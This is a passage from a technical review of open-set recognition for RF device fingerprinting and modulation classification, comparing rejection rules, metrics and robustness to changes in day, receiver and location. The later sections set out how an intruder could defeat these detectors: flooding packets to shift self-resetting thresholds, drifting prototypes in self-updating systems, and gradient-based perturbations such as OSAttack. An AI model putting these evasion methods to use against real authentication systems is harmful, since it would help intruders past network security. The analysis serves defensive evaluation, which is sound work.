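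The rule assumes that whatever distinguishes class $k$ from the other known classes also distinguishes it from unknown signals. This is more plausible when there are many known classes to learn from. The rule can also make the network large. In *Deep Learning Approaches for Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric, 2020), every authorised device needed its own branch of about 80,000 weights. In their later, larger study, the devices share everything except the last layer, and each adds only 81 weights.

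### Training on known outsiders

Engineers can often record some unauthorised transmitters and train on them. They can give the network a single known-or-unknown output, add an "outsider" class to a softmax classifier, or use the recordings as extra negative examples in a one-vs-all network. All three methods assume that future unknown signals will resemble the recorded ones. *OpenGAN* (2021), a paper on image recognition, warns that such a classifier may overfit to the outsiders it was trained on.

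Draganov, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Recognition through Unsupervised and Class-Distance Learning*, encountered this overfitting with WiFi fingerprints. To address it, they stopped the rejection part of the network from changing the features it shares with the classifier. They trained on 100 known devices and a varying number of outsiders, then tested on 400 devices not used in training.

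| Outsider devices in training | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.5% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 75.9% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| 200 | 83.4% | 13.8% |

Detection rose as the number of outsiders increased to 100, partly because the system rejected more signals of every kind. Only the increase from 100 to 200 outsiders improved both rates.

The rejection part also received each signal's distance from the centre of every known class. With neither these distances nor an extra training task that used no labels, the detection rate was 66.4% and the false alarm rate was 13.2%. Adding only the distances raised the detection rate to 82.8% and the false alarm rate to 17.2%.

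### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The rule rejects a signal $x$ when the squared error of its rebuilt version $\hat{x}$, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. It assumes that an autoencoder trained on known signals will rebuild unknown signals poorly. Training needs no class labels, but the autoencoder alone cannot classify known signals.

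The assumption that an autoencoder will reconstruct unknown signals poorly is reasonable when those signals have a different structure from known ones. It is much weaker for device fingerprinting, where two devices may send the same message with the same modulation and differ only in small hardware flaws. An autoencoder that can reconstruct one device's signal can reconstruct most of the other's.

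### Distances to class centres

OpenMax measures distances in a network that nobody trained to keep each class together. Centre loss adds this aim to training. With $h$ for the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and $c_y$ for the centre of the correct class, the loss becomes:

$$L=-\log p_y+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert h-c_y\rVert^2$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training pulls each signal towards its class centre. Prototype methods also classify by distance, assigning each signal to the class with the nearest centre, or prototype. They reject the signal if that distance exceeds the limit for the class. This assumes that unknown signals will land outside the tight clusters of known signals.

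Rejecting signals that fall outside the clusters of known signals often fails when an unknown modulation resembles a known one. In *The Importance of Expert Knowledge for Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested this rule on several networks trained on 10 of the 12 modulations in a simulated dataset, Sig-2019. When the boundaries contained 95% of the known signals, existing methods rejected only about 5% to 12% of signals from the two unknown modulations, because the rest fell inside the clusters.

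One method gives each class a second point that represents everything outside the class. Training moves the class's signals away from that point but keeps them within a fixed radius of it, then gathers them around a prototype at the edge. This raised the rejection rate to about 62.5%.

The input made an equally large difference. Li and colleagues treated 2FSK and 8FSK, which shift the carrier among two and eight frequencies, as unknown classes and the related 4FSK as a known one. With false alarms at about 6%, networks rejected 11% of the unknown signals using the original I/Q data, 29% using phase and amplitude, and 75% using the frequency spectrum and amplitude. A network trained only to separate the known classes can discard the information needed to detect an unknown one.

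### Class-conditional Gaussian models

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, combined class clusters with reconstruction. Their method, CGDL, uses a variational autoencoder, which turns each input into a small Gaussian distribution over features, with mean $m_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for feature $j$. Training penalises the distance between this distribution and a Gaussian for the correct class $k$, whose mean is $\mu^{(k)}$ and whose variances are all 1:

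$$D_{KL}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\Big(\sigma_j^2+(m_j-\mu_j^{(k)})^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\Big)$$

The total loss adds the reconstruction error and the classification loss. After training, the designer fits a Gaussian with means $a_{k,j}$ and variances $s_{k,j}^2$ to the features of each class. For a new input with features $h$, the method computes:

$$P_k(h)=1-\prod_j \Pr\big(|t_j-a_{k,j}|\le|h_j-a_{k,j}|\big),\qquad t_j\sim\mathcal{N}(a_{k,j},s_{k,j}^2)$$

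$P_k$ is 1 at the class average and falls towards 0 as all the features move away from it. In the follow-up paper, *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020), the system rejects an input if $P_k$ is below a threshold for every class or if the reconstruction error is too large. This assumes that an unknown input will be far from every class in feature space or hard to reconstruct.

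The formula for $P_k$ is a lenient test of how far a signal is from the class average. If a single feature equals the average, the product is zero and $P_k$ is 1, however far out the other features are. Sun and colleagues used 32 features. If all 32 are the same number of standard deviations from the average, $P_k$ drops below 0.5 only when that number exceeds about 2.3. Much of the rejection may therefore depend on the reconstruction error.

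### Generated outsiders

If real outsiders are scarce, a network can make artificial ones. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) combined this idea with OpenMax. OpenGAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers $n$ into fake examples while a discriminator $D$ learns to tell them from real ones:

$$\max_D\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_n[\log(1-D(G(n)))]$$

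Here $x$ is a real example from a known class and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. After training, the designer discards the generator and rejects any input for which $D$ is below a threshold. This assumes that real unknown signals will resemble the generator's imperfect imitations of known signals. A perfect generator would copy the known classes exactly, which would make the discriminator useless for rejection. OpenGAN therefore relies on a validation set to choose a good version of the discriminator.

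Li and colleagues instead trained the generator to produce fake signals that resemble real ones but lie closer to the point representing everything outside a class than to that class's prototype. On RadioML 2016.10A, this raised the AUROC of their full system from 0.895 to 0.926.

### How the rules compare on modulation signals

Li and colleagues tested many of these rules with the same basic network on five modulation datasets. The table gives the mean AUROC over five random choices of unknown modulations.

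| Rule | RadioML 2016.10A | Sig-2019 | RadioML 2018.01A | HisarMod 2019.1 | MIMOSigRef-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.564 | 0.811 | 0.804 |
| OpenMax | 0.602 | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Prototype distance | 0.677 | 0.702 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.828 |
| CGDL | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.565 |
| OpenGAN | 0.699 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.670 | 0.621 |
| Li and colleagues' rule, without generated outsiders | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.943 | 0.928 |

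Prototype distance was the only established rule in the table to beat softmax confidence on all five datasets. OpenGAN did better than prototype distance on three datasets and much worse on the other two. CGDL, which had set records on images, did worse than softmax confidence on four.

The last row reflects more than the choice of rule, because that system also received the signal's amplitude, phase and frequency spectrum. When Li and colleagues gave the same extra inputs to the prototype method on RadioML 2016.10A, its AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.753, still well below 0.879. They also ran the competing methods themselves, and authors seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

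The averages include signals as weak as −20 dB, where noise hides nearly everything and all the methods perform alike. On RadioML 2018.01A, several of the older rules got worse as the signal became clearer. Li and colleagues suggest that a clearer signal helps the network classify known modulations but also leads it to assign unknown ones to known classes.

### Five rules on 163 WiFi transmitters

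Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested how a rejection rule performs as the list of authorised devices grows, which cannot be tested with modulation datasets. They used 163 WiFi transmitters in an indoor testbed with radios one metre apart in a grid. A receiver near the centre recorded more than 300,000 packets over five days. The networks used only the first 256 I/Q samples of each packet, which contain the preamble, a fixed opening sequence that every device sends.

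Hanna and his co-authors compared one-vs-all, OpenMax, an autoencoder, a single known-or-unknown output, and a classifier with an extra outsider class. They measured accuracy as the average of the detection rate and the share of known signals that the system accepts, so guessing gives 50%. For each setting, they drew ten random choices of authorised and outside devices and tested on 63 unseen devices. The repeated draws mattered because, in a trial with one-vs-all, the choice of devices shifted the median accuracy by up to 9%.

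Without any known outsiders in training, the best rule depended on the number of authorised devices:

- **Autoencoder:** It was the most accurate rule with three authorised devices and got worse as the number grew. With many devices it learned what WiFi signals in general look like, so it could rebuild the intruders' signals too.
- **OpenMax:** It improved up to 20 devices and then declined slightly. With few devices, the network's high confidence produced activations that the Weibull step treated as extreme, which caused false alarms.
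- **One-vs-all:** It improved steadily and averaged above 90% with more than 20 devices, because each output had more examples of what to reject.

With five devices, all three were about equally accurate. The two rules that learn rejection entirely from outsiders cannot work without them.

Hanna and his co-authors also compared one-vs-all networks of different sizes, all with ten authorised devices. The largest, with 890,170 weights and a separate branch for each device, was the best at identifying authorised devices. However, it was worse at rejecting unknown devices than some smaller networks, including one with 152,170 weights in which the devices shared a branch. According to them, a large branch for device 1 can also learn the characteristics of devices 2 to 10, which lowers the error on the training and validation data but does not help the branch reject an eleventh device. Shrinking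 the part that extracts features from the signal, by contrast, made the network worse at both tasks. Designers who choose a network by its accuracy on known classes can therefore pick one that is worse at rejection, and they need data from held-out unknown devices to notice this.

A one-vs-all network trained with 10 authorised and 50 known outside devices gave the best result. It was 98% accurate on recordings from the same days as the training data, but only 80% accurate on recordings from another day. Training on known outside devices improved every rule that could use them. In the earlier study, which used 71 transmitters, 25 known outside devices raised average accuracy from below 90% to 96.8%.

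These outsiders were unusually good stand-ins for the unseen devices because all the transmitters used one of three WiFi modules from the same manufacturer, stood in the same grid and sent the same preamble. Hanna and his co-authors did not simulate intruders that use different hardware or shape their signals to be accepted, though a real intruder may do either.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems combine several of these rules with larger networks. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for LoRa devices. The system computes two spectrograms of each signal, one with finer time resolution and one with finer frequency resolution. Dividing each column by the previous one cancels most of the channel's effect, because the channel hardly changes between columns.

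A vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, extracts features from each spectrogram. A classifier uses these features to identify the device. An autoencoder also reconstructs the features and rejects the signal if the reconstruction error is too large. Using learned features instead of the raw signal keeps the reconstruction focused on what distinguishes devices.

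Ma and colleagues trained the system on ten devices and tested it against five others, which they call rogue devices, one at a time. They compared it with three alternatives that used the same features. One was OpenMax. Another rejects a signal that lies too far from its 15 nearest training examples. ELogitNorm changes the training loss by scaling the scores according to the distance from the class boundaries, then rejects signals with a low top score. At a location with an SNR of 20 to 30 dB, the AUROC values were:

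| Rogue device | Transformers and autoencoder | Nearest neighbours | OpenMax | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoPy4 | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.874 |
| Mbed1261 | 0.725 | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.382 |
| Mbed1272 | 0.840 | 0.717 | 0.569 | 0.997 |
| Seeeduino | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.858 | 0.832 |
| Dragino | 0.915 | 0.752 | 0.873 | 0.586 |

The new system has the highest average, 0.81, but it is the best choice for only one of the five devices. ELogitNorm is almost perfect against the Mbed1272 and worse than chance against the Mbed1261. The worst case matters more than the best because the designer cannot choose the intruder's hardware, and the new system's worst score (0.725) is barely above that of nearest neighbours (0.717). The new system has trouble detecting the LoPy4 and Mbed1261 because the ten known devices were of the same two models.

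Signal quality had an even larger effect. The new system's AUROC was at least 0.985 for every rogue device above 40 dB, but between 0.557 and 0.701 at 10 to 20 dB. The OpenMax figures are in doubt because Ma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. At that value their printed formula leaves every score unchanged, so their code presumably numbers the ranks differently. The rogue devices transmitted normally, and none tried to imitate a known device.

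Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, worked on recognising drones by their radio signals. Contrastive learning trains the features directly, by pulling signals of the same class together and pushing other classes away:

$$L=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_p/T}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{h_i\cdot h_a/T}}$$

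For each signal $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other signals in the training batch that share its class, and $A(i)$ is the set of all other signals in the batch. The constant $T$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar signals.

The system then generates artificial signals from the known classes and uses those the classifier gets wrong as simulated unknown signals. It adds an "unknown" class and retrains only the classifier's final layer on these signals before applying OpenMax. With 20 known classes and 5 unknown ones, it accepted and correctly named 95.12% of known signals and rejected 96.08% of unknown ones.

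The generated outsiders contributed modestly to this result, since plain OpenMax on the same features already rejected 93.84%. The older Generative OpenMax, which retrains the whole network on generated signals, rejected 93.12%. Before the OpenMax step, its network had assigned no real unknown signals to the "unknown" class. Gao and colleagues got a much larger gain by removing the parts of each recording where the drone was silent, which raised the detection rate from 65.04% to 96.08%.

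The recordings came from drones and controllers indoors or at short range, because many signals from farther away were too weak to use. No sender in the dataset disguised a signal, although the paper was motivated by the need to detect illegal flights.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Open-world Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Augmented Semi-supervised Learning*, sorted unknown transmitters into separate new classes instead of giving them all a single "unknown" label. An operator could then see whether ten rejected signals came from one intruder or from ten. The method groups signals around prototypes. The main experiment used labels for a tenth of the signals from five known devices and no labels for signals from five others.

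This method requires the total number of devices in advance, which a monitoring station would not have. It also trains on unlabelled signals from the unknown transmitters, so an opponent could influence what the system learns by transmitting.

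## Setting the threshold when conditions change

The threshold of a rejection rule determines which mistakes the system makes. Let $s$ be a score that is higher for less familiar signals, such as a reconstruction error. The system rejects a signal when $s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which gives two rates:

$$D(\tau)=\Pr(s>\tau\mid\text{unknown}),\qquad F(\tau)=\Pr(s>\tau\mid\text{known})$$

$D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers both. Designers have recordings of known signals, so they can choose $F$ and calculate the $\tau$ that gives it. $D$ depends on senders they have not yet encountered, so they cannot choose it.

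Hanna and colleagues set their thresholds from training data. For the autoencoder, they used the error that 90% of the training signals stay below, which accepts a false-alarm rate of about 10%. For one-vs-all, they measured how far each output fell short of its target on correctly classified training signals, then set the threshold three standard deviations below the target, but no lower than 0.5. Such thresholds control the false-alarm rate only while new signals resemble the training data.

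### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. It also equals the probability that a random unknown signal scores higher than a random known one, as *SG-OIF* (2025), a paper on image data, points out:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int_0^1 D\,dF=\Pr(s_{\text{unknown}}>s_{\text{known}})$$

If the threshold equals the score of a randomly chosen known signal, $D$ is the share of unknown signals that score above it. The integral averages this share over all known signals.

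Two systems with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at the false-alarm rates an operator can tolerate. For example, systems A and B might both have an AUROC of 0.9. System A scores 90% of unknown signals above every known signal and the other 10% below, so it detects 90% of unknown signals with no false alarms. System B scores 10% of known signals above every unknown signal and the other 90% below, so it detects nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 10%.

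Some papers therefore report one error rate with the other held fixed, but they differ on which rate to fix. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of known inputs that a system rejects when it detects 95% of unknown ones. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on welding, defines it as the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones.

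Confusion over which class counts as positive can lead to bad advice. For LoRa signals at 30 to 40 dB, Ma and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.0041 for high-security uses and 0.0037 where convenience matters more. Their system rejects reconstruction errors above the threshold, so 0.0041 is looser and admits more intruders. They seem to have swapped the two recommendations.

### When unknown signals are rare

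Suppose a receiver hears 10,000 packets an hour, of which 10 come from unknown devices. A system with 90% detection and 5% false alarms catches 9 of the 10. It also rejects 5% of the 9,990 known packets, which is about 500. With $\pi$ for the share of packets that are unknown, the share of alarms that are real is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{9}{9+499.5}\approx 1.8\%$$

An operator would have to check about 56 alarms to find one intruder packet. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or 9 false alarms an hour. Few fingerprinting tests can measure a rate that low. Ma and colleagues tested 1,000 packets from legitimate devices at each location, so a single false alarm at a location gives a rate of 0.1%.

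AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, and *What Information Matters?* warns that it can look too optimistic when unknown inputs are rare. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, reports the error at a chosen threshold separately because AUROC measures something different.

Measures that include precision do depend on $\pi$, so they are only as realistic as the mix of signals in the test. In *Leveraging AI Approaches for Robust Wireless Security*, Wang chooses the threshold of an open-set fingerprinting system by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The system in the example above has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the packets are unknown and 0.03 if one in a thousand is. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced test will usually produce far too many false alarms on a real network.

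### Another day

In *Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, Quadar (2026) reviewed more than 40 studies and found that systems with over 95% accuracy in the laboratory commonly lost 20% to 70% under realistic conditions. One of Quadar's own systems identified 99.6% of signals correctly on the day of training but only 52.1% on another day, an improvement on 37.5%.

When conditions change, it matters whether an open-set system rejects more authorised devices or accepts more outside ones. Hanna and colleagues trained on recordings from four days and tested on a fifth. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for OpenMax and one-vs-all, and by about 5 for the autoencoder. For OpenMax and one-vs-all, detection of outside devices barely changed, and nearly all of the loss came from rejecting authorised devices. Hanna and colleagues find this reasonable, since the networks had learned nothing about the outside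 devices that could go out of date.

The accuracy figure averages the rates of correct decisions on unknown and known signals, so the size of the change is easy to miss. If the detection rate stays the same, a 15-point fall in accuracy means that the false-alarm rate rose by about 30 points. On the network with 10,000 packets an hour, that would add about 3,000 false alarms an hour.

Resetting the threshold does not fully fix this. When training included known outside devices, AUROC also fell by about 15 points on the new day. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the scores had become worse at separating known from unknown devices. A looser threshold would accept the authorised devices again, but it would also accept more outsiders.

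When Hanna and his co-authors trained a one-vs-all network on more recording days, false alarms fell and detection hardly changed. Adding the second day, recorded two months after the first, helped most, while the remaining days were consecutive. A designer who can record on only a few days should probably spread them out.

Comparisons between days also have to account for the choice of devices, which alone moved the median accuracy by up to 9 points. Retraining the same network on the same devices had less effect, with the middle half of the results spanning at most 3 points.

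### Another receiver

Yao and colleagues used WiSig, a public collection of WiFi recordings, to measure the effect of new receiver hardware, with 37 registered transmitters and 77 unknown ones. They trained the system on recordings from one receiver and tested it on recordings from another. The system got 20 labelled recordings of each registered transmitter from the new receiver, totalling a few milliseconds of signal per transmitter, but none of unknown transmitters.

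CRODA-ST trains on labelled signals from both receivers and pulls signals from the same device together. It also penalises features that reveal which receiver made the recording, and smooths the predictions around each signal. The table compares its detection rate with those of five other methods, all of which had the same labelled recordings, when the system rejects 10% of known signals.

| Method | Detection, original receiver | Detection, new receiver | AUROC, new receiver |
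|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74% | 24% | 0.833 |
| PCPD (prototypes, aligned receivers) | 61% | 54% | 0.856 |
| DANN with Weibull model | 79% | 70% | 0.891 |
| FTAN (aligned receivers, softmax confidence) | 85% | 70% | 0.907 |
| MeDAE (distance to class centres) | 97% | 90% | 0.952 |
| CRODA-ST | 97% | 95% | 0.969 |

OpenMax and PCPD have similar AUROC values on the new receiver, but PCPD detects more than twice as many unknown signals at this false-alarm rate. Methods that align the two receivers can also identify known devices well but reject unknown signals poorly. DANN correctly identified 90% of known signals on the new receiver, close to CRODA-ST's 91%, but it accepted 30% of unknown signals as known, compared with 5% for CRODA-ST.

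Yao and colleagues chose the threshold for these figures from each receiver's own test signals, which an operator cannot do in advance. For deployment, they set the threshold so that 80% of known signals on the original receiver pass. On the new receiver, the system then rejected 25% of known signals and accepted only 0.75% of unknown ones. The low acceptance rate is impressive, but rejecting a quarter of legitimate traffic would cause about 2,500 false alarms an hour in the earlier example. Most of these come from setting the threshold to reject 20% of known signals on the original receiver, and the change of receiver added 5 percentage points. With only the part of the method that uses labels to hold each class in place, the system rejected 38% of known signals.

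The main result also comes from the most favourable of ten receiver pairs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, CRODA-ST accepted 4.7% of unknown signals with the pair in the table, but the share reached 28.2% with another pair and averaged about 13% across all ten. The number of registered devices used in the table also gave the lowest of six results, and the others ranged from 7.6% to 16.4%.

The number of labelled recordings seems to affect identification more than the day of testing. In a separate test of a variant of the method, with two labelled and six unlabelled recordings per device, the system identified 70% of known signals on the same day and 68% on another. With four labelled and four unlabelled, it identified about 82% and 81%. The main test, with 20 labelled recordings, reached 91%. Each time a receiver changes, someone has to collect labelled recordings from every registered device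 and be sure which device sent them.

### Another location

Ma and colleagues trained their LoRa system on signals recorded one metre from the receiver, with simulated noise and echoes added, and then moved the transmitters around a lecture theatre. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the share of known signals rejected equals the share of unknown signals accepted. For an unregistered LoPy4, it was 1% above 40 dB, 10% at 30 to 40 dB, 33% at 20 to 30 dB and 43% at 10 to 20 dB.

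Identification of registered devices degraded much less. At 20 to 30 dB, the system still identified 91.1% of their packets correctly, but a threshold set to equalize the two error rates would admit a third of the LoPy4's packets and reject a third of the legitimate ones. An operator who monitors only the accuracy on registered devices would notice the problem late.

Some fingerprints persist after a move. Kong and Chen (2026), in *CSI-RFF*, used channel state information, a WiFi receiver's estimate of the distortion in each narrow slice of the band. Part of that distortion is a small ripple from the transmitter's circuits. They separated the ripple from the effect of the room and averaged it over several measurements to reduce noise. The ripple's shape stayed stable over 14 months but its strength varied, so they normalised the strength.

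Researchers built a library of fingerprints from 15 WiFi cards in one room and tested it in another room about 15 days later. They treated each card in turn as the legitimate device and the other 14 as impostors that did not alter their signals.

| Measurements per fingerprint | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with no false alarms | 61.3% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 99.96% |
| Detection with at most 1% false alarms | 84.8% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.98% |

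Results were nearly the same when a robot carried the cards at half a metre per second. Averaging improves detection without more false alarms, but the sender has to transmit 20 times before the system decides. The conditions were good, with the sender in plain view 2 to 3 metres away and an average SNR of 34 dB. At the longest setting, each card had at most about 100 test fingerprints, so zero false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

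The averages in this study also hide the hardest cases. Kong and Chen compared five anomaly detectors at false-alarm rates of at most 1%, and all five averaged around 99% detection. Their worst results, mainly for cards of the same model, ranged from 96% for nearest neighbours to 0.9% for local outlier factor, which compares how densely points cluster. An intruder can create these hard cases by buying the same model of card.

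Testing in a second room, as Kong and Chen did, also helps detect a system that recognises the room instead of the device. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) warns that this can happen when each device has its own channel conditions in the data.

### Room for an intruder

An operator who gets thousands of false alarms after a change of day or receiver has a strong reason to loosen the threshold. Any signal that passed the old threshold also passes a looser one, so loosening can never make an intruder's task harder. The linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method gives an idea of how much easier it becomes. An intruder with score $s$ needs a budget of about:

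$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{s-\tau}{\sum_i|\partial s/\partial x_i|}$$

If an intruder's signal scores 10, raising the threshold from 4 to 7 means the intruder has to lower its score by only 3 points instead of 6.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect for devices that made no attempt to pass as known ones. When they loosened the threshold to accept 85% of known signals on the original receiver instead of 40%, the share of unknown signals accepted on the new receiver rose from 0.13% to 1.12%. A sender who adjusts the signal should be accepted more often, but they did not test one, so it is unknown how much the looser threshold helps a deliberate intruder. An impostor can also exploit the errors that the shift itself causes.

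Making features less sensitive to changing conditions can weaken the detection of unknown devices, even if the threshold stays the same. *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification* (2026) describes a LoRa fingerprinting method built to stay stable across conditions. It detected unregistered devices with an AUROC of 0.69, while a plainer network reached 0.80 with the same kind of score. The paper gives two reasons. The method reconstructs signals from unregistered devices almost as accurately as those from registered ones, so the reconstruction error barely separates them. It also compresses unusual values to keep the fingerprints stable, but those values help to identify unregistered devices.

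Tolerating ordinary shift does not always reduce detection. The extra recording days in Hanna and colleagues' study reduced false alarms with little effect on detection, and Kong and Chen's averaging improved detection at the same false-alarm rate. Both methods give the system better information about known devices. A looser threshold only makes the system accept more signals, so it makes sense to try the other methods first.

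### Systems that update themselves

Collecting new labelled recordings is slow, so some systems instead adjust themselves to the traffic they receive. The simplest version resets the threshold at regular intervals so that a fixed share of recent packets scores above it. An opponent can exploit this with very little traffic. Suppose the system resets its threshold every hour to reject 5% of the last 10,000 packets, all of them genuine. If an opponent adds 526 packets with extremely high scores, these make up 5% of the new total. The new threshold then lies above the score of every genuine packet, and an intruder whose score is no higher than the highest genuine score will pass.

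Even 300 such packets would cut the share of genuine packets above the threshold from 5% to about 2%. The burst would trigger more alarms in the hour it arrived, but if the opponent kept sending at the same rate, the alarm rate would return to 5% after the reset and look normal.

Other systems update the model. Li, Li and colleagues, in *RFF-TTA*, published in 2026, describe a fingerprinting system that stores a prototype for each device. As each batch of unlabelled signals arrives, the system guesses which device sent each signal and keeps only its most confident guesses. It averages their features into a new prototype $\bar{h}_t$ and moves the stored prototype $c_t$ towards it:

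$$c_t=\gamma c_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\bar{h}_t,\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

In tests on ten mobile phones, whose fingerprints change with temperature and workload, the system trained on one day's recordings and classified 80.9% of signals correctly three days later, compared with 71.3% for the best competing method. Two existing self-updating methods gave unstable results, and one was less accurate than the network with no updates. Li and his co-authors attribute such failures to wrong guesses. If a system assigns some of phone 1's signals to phone 2, phone 2's prototype moves towards phone 1, and the system then assigns even more of phone 1's signals to phone 2.

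An opponent could cause the same drift on purpose. With $\gamma=0.5$, each update halves the weight of the old prototype, so if all the signals used for one device came from an opponent, the original prototype would keep only about 3% of its weight after five batches. The opponent could begin with signals close enough to pass and move a little further with each batch. Keeping only confident guesses offers limited protection, because an opponent can craft signals that get high confidence. Genuine traffic from the device would dilute the attack. If it supplied half the signals used, the prototype would settle about halfway between the genuine signals and the opponent's. Li and his co-authors tested only registered phones and no attackers, so this attack is inferred from the update rule and has not yet been demonstrated on their system.

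Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind outside radio, on models that update while in use. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which a small fraction of malicious inputs in a batch took control of such models. One attacker built the inputs on a substitute model and so did not need access to the target's internals. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies a less visible attack, in which inputs carrying the attacker's trigger get the label the attacker wants while the labels of all other inputs keep their usual distribution. An operator who watches only the overall mix of labels would miss this attack.

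These experiments support the general concern, but they don't measure the risk to a radio system. Many of the attacked methods update a network's internal statistics or retrain it to be more confident, whereas the phone system only moves prototypes. A radio attacker also has to get the malicious inputs through the air and the receiver.

The risk grows when a system cannot check its updates against older data. *Source-Free Open-World RF Fingerprint Identification* addresses networks where unregistered devices keep appearing and past recordings cannot be kept for privacy reasons. Its method learns the new devices as additional classes, but engineers cannot rerun old recordings to see whether an update has moved the boundary around a registered device. The approach of Yao and colleagues avoids much of this risk because it sets the threshold from recordings made on the original receiver and adapts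 using labelled signals from registered devices. An opponent would have to interfere with the enrolment itself.

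## Testing with computed perturbations

An intruder who cannot influence the threshold can still change the score. Every rejection rule described above passes the signal through a network, so an intruder who has that network can use its gradients to lower the score. With the score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ defined as before, the intruder looks for a change $\delta$ such that:

$$s(x+\delta)\le\tau\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

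High confidence and low reconstruction error are good evidence of a known signal only when nobody is trying to produce them. An ordinary unknown signal that an autoencoder rebuilds well probably resembles the known signals. An attacker can get the same low error by following the gradient, and the resulting signal need not resemble a known one in any way an engineer would recognise. Training makes the autoencoder rebuild known signals well, but it doesn't ensure that the autoencoder rebuilds all other signals badly. Confidence has the same weakness, because closed-set training doesn't teach a network to be unsure about any input.

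### The losses in OSAttack

Yang and colleagues applied this idea to open-set modulation recognition and called their method OSAttack. Their attacker sends an unknown modulation and wants a spectrum monitor to accept it as a known one. They state the aim as raising the open space risk, the share of accepted signals that are really unknown:

$$R=\frac{\text{unknown signals accepted}}{\text{all signals accepted}}$$

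The attack perturbs only unknown signals, so it can raise $R$ only by getting more of them accepted. It has a one-step version based on FGSM and an iterated version based on PGD. Both work by raising or lowering a loss, and the four recognisers in the study require three different losses.

**OpenMax and centre loss.** In this study the centre-loss recogniser, like OpenMax, rejects a signal when its winning probability is too low. The attack lowers the cross-entropy for $y^*$, the known class that the network already favours:

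$$\ell=-\log p_{y^*}$$

For OpenMax, the printed attack formula uses the network's ordinary scores, before the Weibull step revises them. The attack therefore raises one class's score without targeting the quantity used to decide rejection.

**CGDL.** This recogniser checks both the features and the reconstruction, so the loss combines two terms, where $\tilde{x}$ is the rebuilt signal and MSE is the mean squared error:

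$$\ell=\tfrac12\big(-\log p_{y^*}\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MSE}(x,\tilde{x})$$

The first term pulls the features towards a known class, and the second makes the signal easier to rebuild. The equal weights are arbitrary because the two terms are on different scales, and Yang and her co-authors report no other weighting.

**OpenGAN.** With $D(x)$ again for the discriminator's estimate that the signal is real, the attack raises the loss

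$$\ell=-\,y_g\log D(x)-(1-y_g)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

where $y_g$ is 1 if $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold close to 1, and 0 otherwise. For a rejected signal, $y_g=0$, and raising the loss raises $D(x)$ as intended. For a signal that already passes, $y_g=1$, and raising the loss lowers $D(x)$, which pushes the signal back towards rejection. If the code follows the printed formula, the attack works against itself on some signals.

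### Results at a budget of 0.06

The experiment used the 18 dB signals of RadioML 2016.10A. The known classes were BPSK, GFSK, CPFSK, PAM4, QAM64, WBFM, AM-DSB and AM-SSB, and the unknown classes were QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16. The table gives the share of unknown signals that each recogniser rejected when the attacker had full access to that recogniser.

| Recogniser | No attack | One step | Iterated |
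|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Centre loss | 25.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CGDL | 33.3% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| OpenGAN | 33.7% | 16.9% | 8.6% |

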